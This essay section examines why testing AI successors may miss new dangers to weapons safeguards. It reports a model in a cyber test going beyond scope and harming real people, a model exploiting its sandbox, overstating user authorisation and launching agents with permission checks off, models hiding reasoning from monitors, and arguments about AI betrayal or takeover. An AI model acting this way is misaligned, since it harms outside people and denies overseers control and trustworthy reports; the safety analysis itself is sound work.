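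A testing arrangement can also become unsafe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the July test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had left internet access on, as it normally did for cybersecurity tests at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

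About a fifth of the 43 runs went wrong. If AISI had looked at only three of them, chosen at random, it would have had nearly a 50% chance of seeing no problem. A few quick checks on a new model can therefore easily miss behaviour this common.

Mythos 5.1 has also found ways around restrictions. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw it use a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. While monitoring use by its own staff, Anthropic found that the model sometimes overstated what a user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. It appeared to be trying to finish its assigned work, and Anthropic rates the sandbox incident as low severity. No one was seeking a weapon in these cases, but they matter for weapons safeguards because filters and access rules also depend on software that a capable model might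 learn to get around.

Greater capability could weaken several safeguards at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether different alignment techniques tend to fail independently or for shared reasons. For example, a model that recognises tests and can leave things out of its written reasoning makes both behavioural tests and monitoring of that reasoning less reliable. A developer who counted on each as a backup for the other would have less protection against the successor than expected.

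Retesting a more capable successor helps catch some new dangers, especially when testers write new attacks and examine many runs. Monitoring real use can catch more. Neither guarantees that testers will think of every new way to cause harm before a model finds it.

### Conditions that nobody can test safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in their 2025 book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the time when AI systems aren't powerful enough to kill everyone, and "After" is the time when they could do so if they preferred to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can safely learn from failed tests only Before, but that their methods also have to work After.

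In their view, a weaker AI system and a superintelligent one face different choices. The weaker system has no realistic chance of taking over and doesn't see itself as having one, but a superintelligent system would. To apply what they learned from the weaker system, researchers would need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable. They couldn't fully test that theory until an AI had a real chance to betray them.

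Yudkowsky and Soares compare judging a more capable successor by an earlier model's tests to deciding whether a co-worker called Bob should become dictator of a country. His good behaviour as pretend dictator of a town wouldn't be much reassurance, because the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out. He would face a very different temptation if he commanded a real army.

They also use an example from physics. Newton's theory was accurate in a huge range of cases, but it would have failed for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A theory can therefore fit a large amount of evidence from familiar conditions and still fail completely in new ones.

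Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over, then train it not to use that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would solve the problem. They are worried about an AI that researchers can't fool, and they argue that telling a model it has a weapon is different from the model building and understanding one itself. *AGI Ruin*, an earlier statement of the same position, says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

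A common reply is that progress will be gradual, so no model will be very different from the last. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the argument answers that gradual progress "does not change the need to generalize across" the situation in which people can observe and learn from their failures and the one in which failure kills them.

Another version of this answer uses invented numbers. Suppose 24 things change between the two situations. Researchers notice early signs of 12 and predict another six, which they create deliberately in tests. The last six still surprise them, and a third of the previously effective safety methods stop working.

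Some researchers at the companies are more optimistic. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog considers early AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of work. It argues that if such a system were misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. Developers could then correct the problem, so they wouldn't have to get everything right at the first attempt.

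Some evidence also suggests that safety methods can carry over to larger models. In a separate Anthropic study, AI systems looked for ways to reduce known alignment failures such as deception, and the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large as the original. But neither model had an opportunity to kill its testers, so the result doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's objection. The two sides mainly disagree about whether methods for detecting misalignment will still work on the first system dangerous enough to need them.

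The argument applies only partly to weapons testing, because the danger there comes from a person who misuses a model. A red teamer can send the same request as a real attacker, so the model may face almost the same choice in a test as in real use. But testers can't safely recreate the later part, in which someone uses the model's help to make and release a weapon. If a developer has misjudged that part, it may learn of the mistake only from an attack. Most people would survive such an attack and could learn from it, but it could still kill a great many.

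### How much neighbouring models can tell you

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, dangerous abilities should appear in a weak form first, which gives developers time to respond. Gradual progress therefore eases the worry about models that are safe only because they can't do harm, and it weakens the argument about untested conditions. It does little to stop a successor from refusing harmful requests less reliably, since a change in training can cause that even if capability stays the same.

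Models have sometimes improved little at biology from one release to the next. Biologists who red-teamed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or worse. Other releases have brought much larger gains. In April 2026, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in many test scores from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and decided not to make the new model generally available because of it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state.

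Abilities don't all improve together. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each found flaws in about 80% of attempts. But Opus 5 went on to take full control of the software 4 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1. Someone who measured only how often they found flaws would have thought the models were about equally dangerous.

Developers can also add safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, for example, restricted dual-use biology in Mythos 5.1 although it placed the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, citing concerning results from uplift trials as a reason for its "very strong biological safeguards".

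Adding safeguards early is the best available answer to the worry that a model passed only because it lacked the ability, since the protections are already in place when a successor gains it. It helps less with the growing harm each failure can do. Filters that let through 1% of attempts may be good enough when a developer first adds them but too weak two models later. Early safeguards also have to suit the threat that eventually appears. Anthropic designed its earlier biological filter to stop novices, and it let several experts through.

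A third approach is to extend past trends and leave a margin for error. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's June release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability. But the results were consistent with a roughly normal improvement, and a little additional evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

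That was a reasonable judgement for a short assessment, but it depended on how quickly models were improving. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a safety margin that would previously have lasted a year would last only about six months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the trend is also becoming harder to measure. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. All this evidence concerns software, AI research or control of AI, and biological ability may be improving at a different rate. To extrapolate in biology, a developer would need a series of results from biological tests that models haven't yet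 saturated.

Retesting every model is the most direct response, and it works best against regressions. It also measures each new model's abilities, so developers don't have to assume that it still can't do what an earlier model couldn't. But its value depends on the tests, and nobody can retest under conditions that would be catastrophic to create.

### How gradual change can hide a crossing

Suppose a developer compares each new model only with the one before it, and treats any increase in help of less than 25% as unimportant. If five models in a row each give 20% more help than the last, every increase falls below that threshold, but the fifth model gives about 2.5 times as much help as the model at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would reveal the total increase. The developer would still have to decide in advance how large an increase matters.

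A small improvement on each step of a project can also make a large difference to the whole. One example is a project with 20 steps that must all work, where success at one step doesn't affect the others.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1% |
| 90% | About 12% |
| 95% | About 36% |

In this example, a rise from 80% to 90% on a question set makes someone about ten times as likely to finish, even though it might look like ordinary progress. In real projects, people can repeat failed steps, so the increase would usually be less abrupt. Testers would be more likely to foresee it if they measured performance on whole long tasks as well as on the separate steps.

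Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to recognise a gradual crossing. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross it, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes a doubling, so Anthropic could already have crossed the threshold.

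When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, it again decided that the model didn't trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. In a securities filing the next day, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on any single test result or other observation of current models.

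The same could happen with CB-2. Mowshowitz thinks the modest improvement in Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross that threshold, but he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back. That might take a better model, or only better tools and instructions for an existing one. If better tools and instructions were enough, no new release would prompt testing, so developers would notice the change only if they kept retesting the models already in use.
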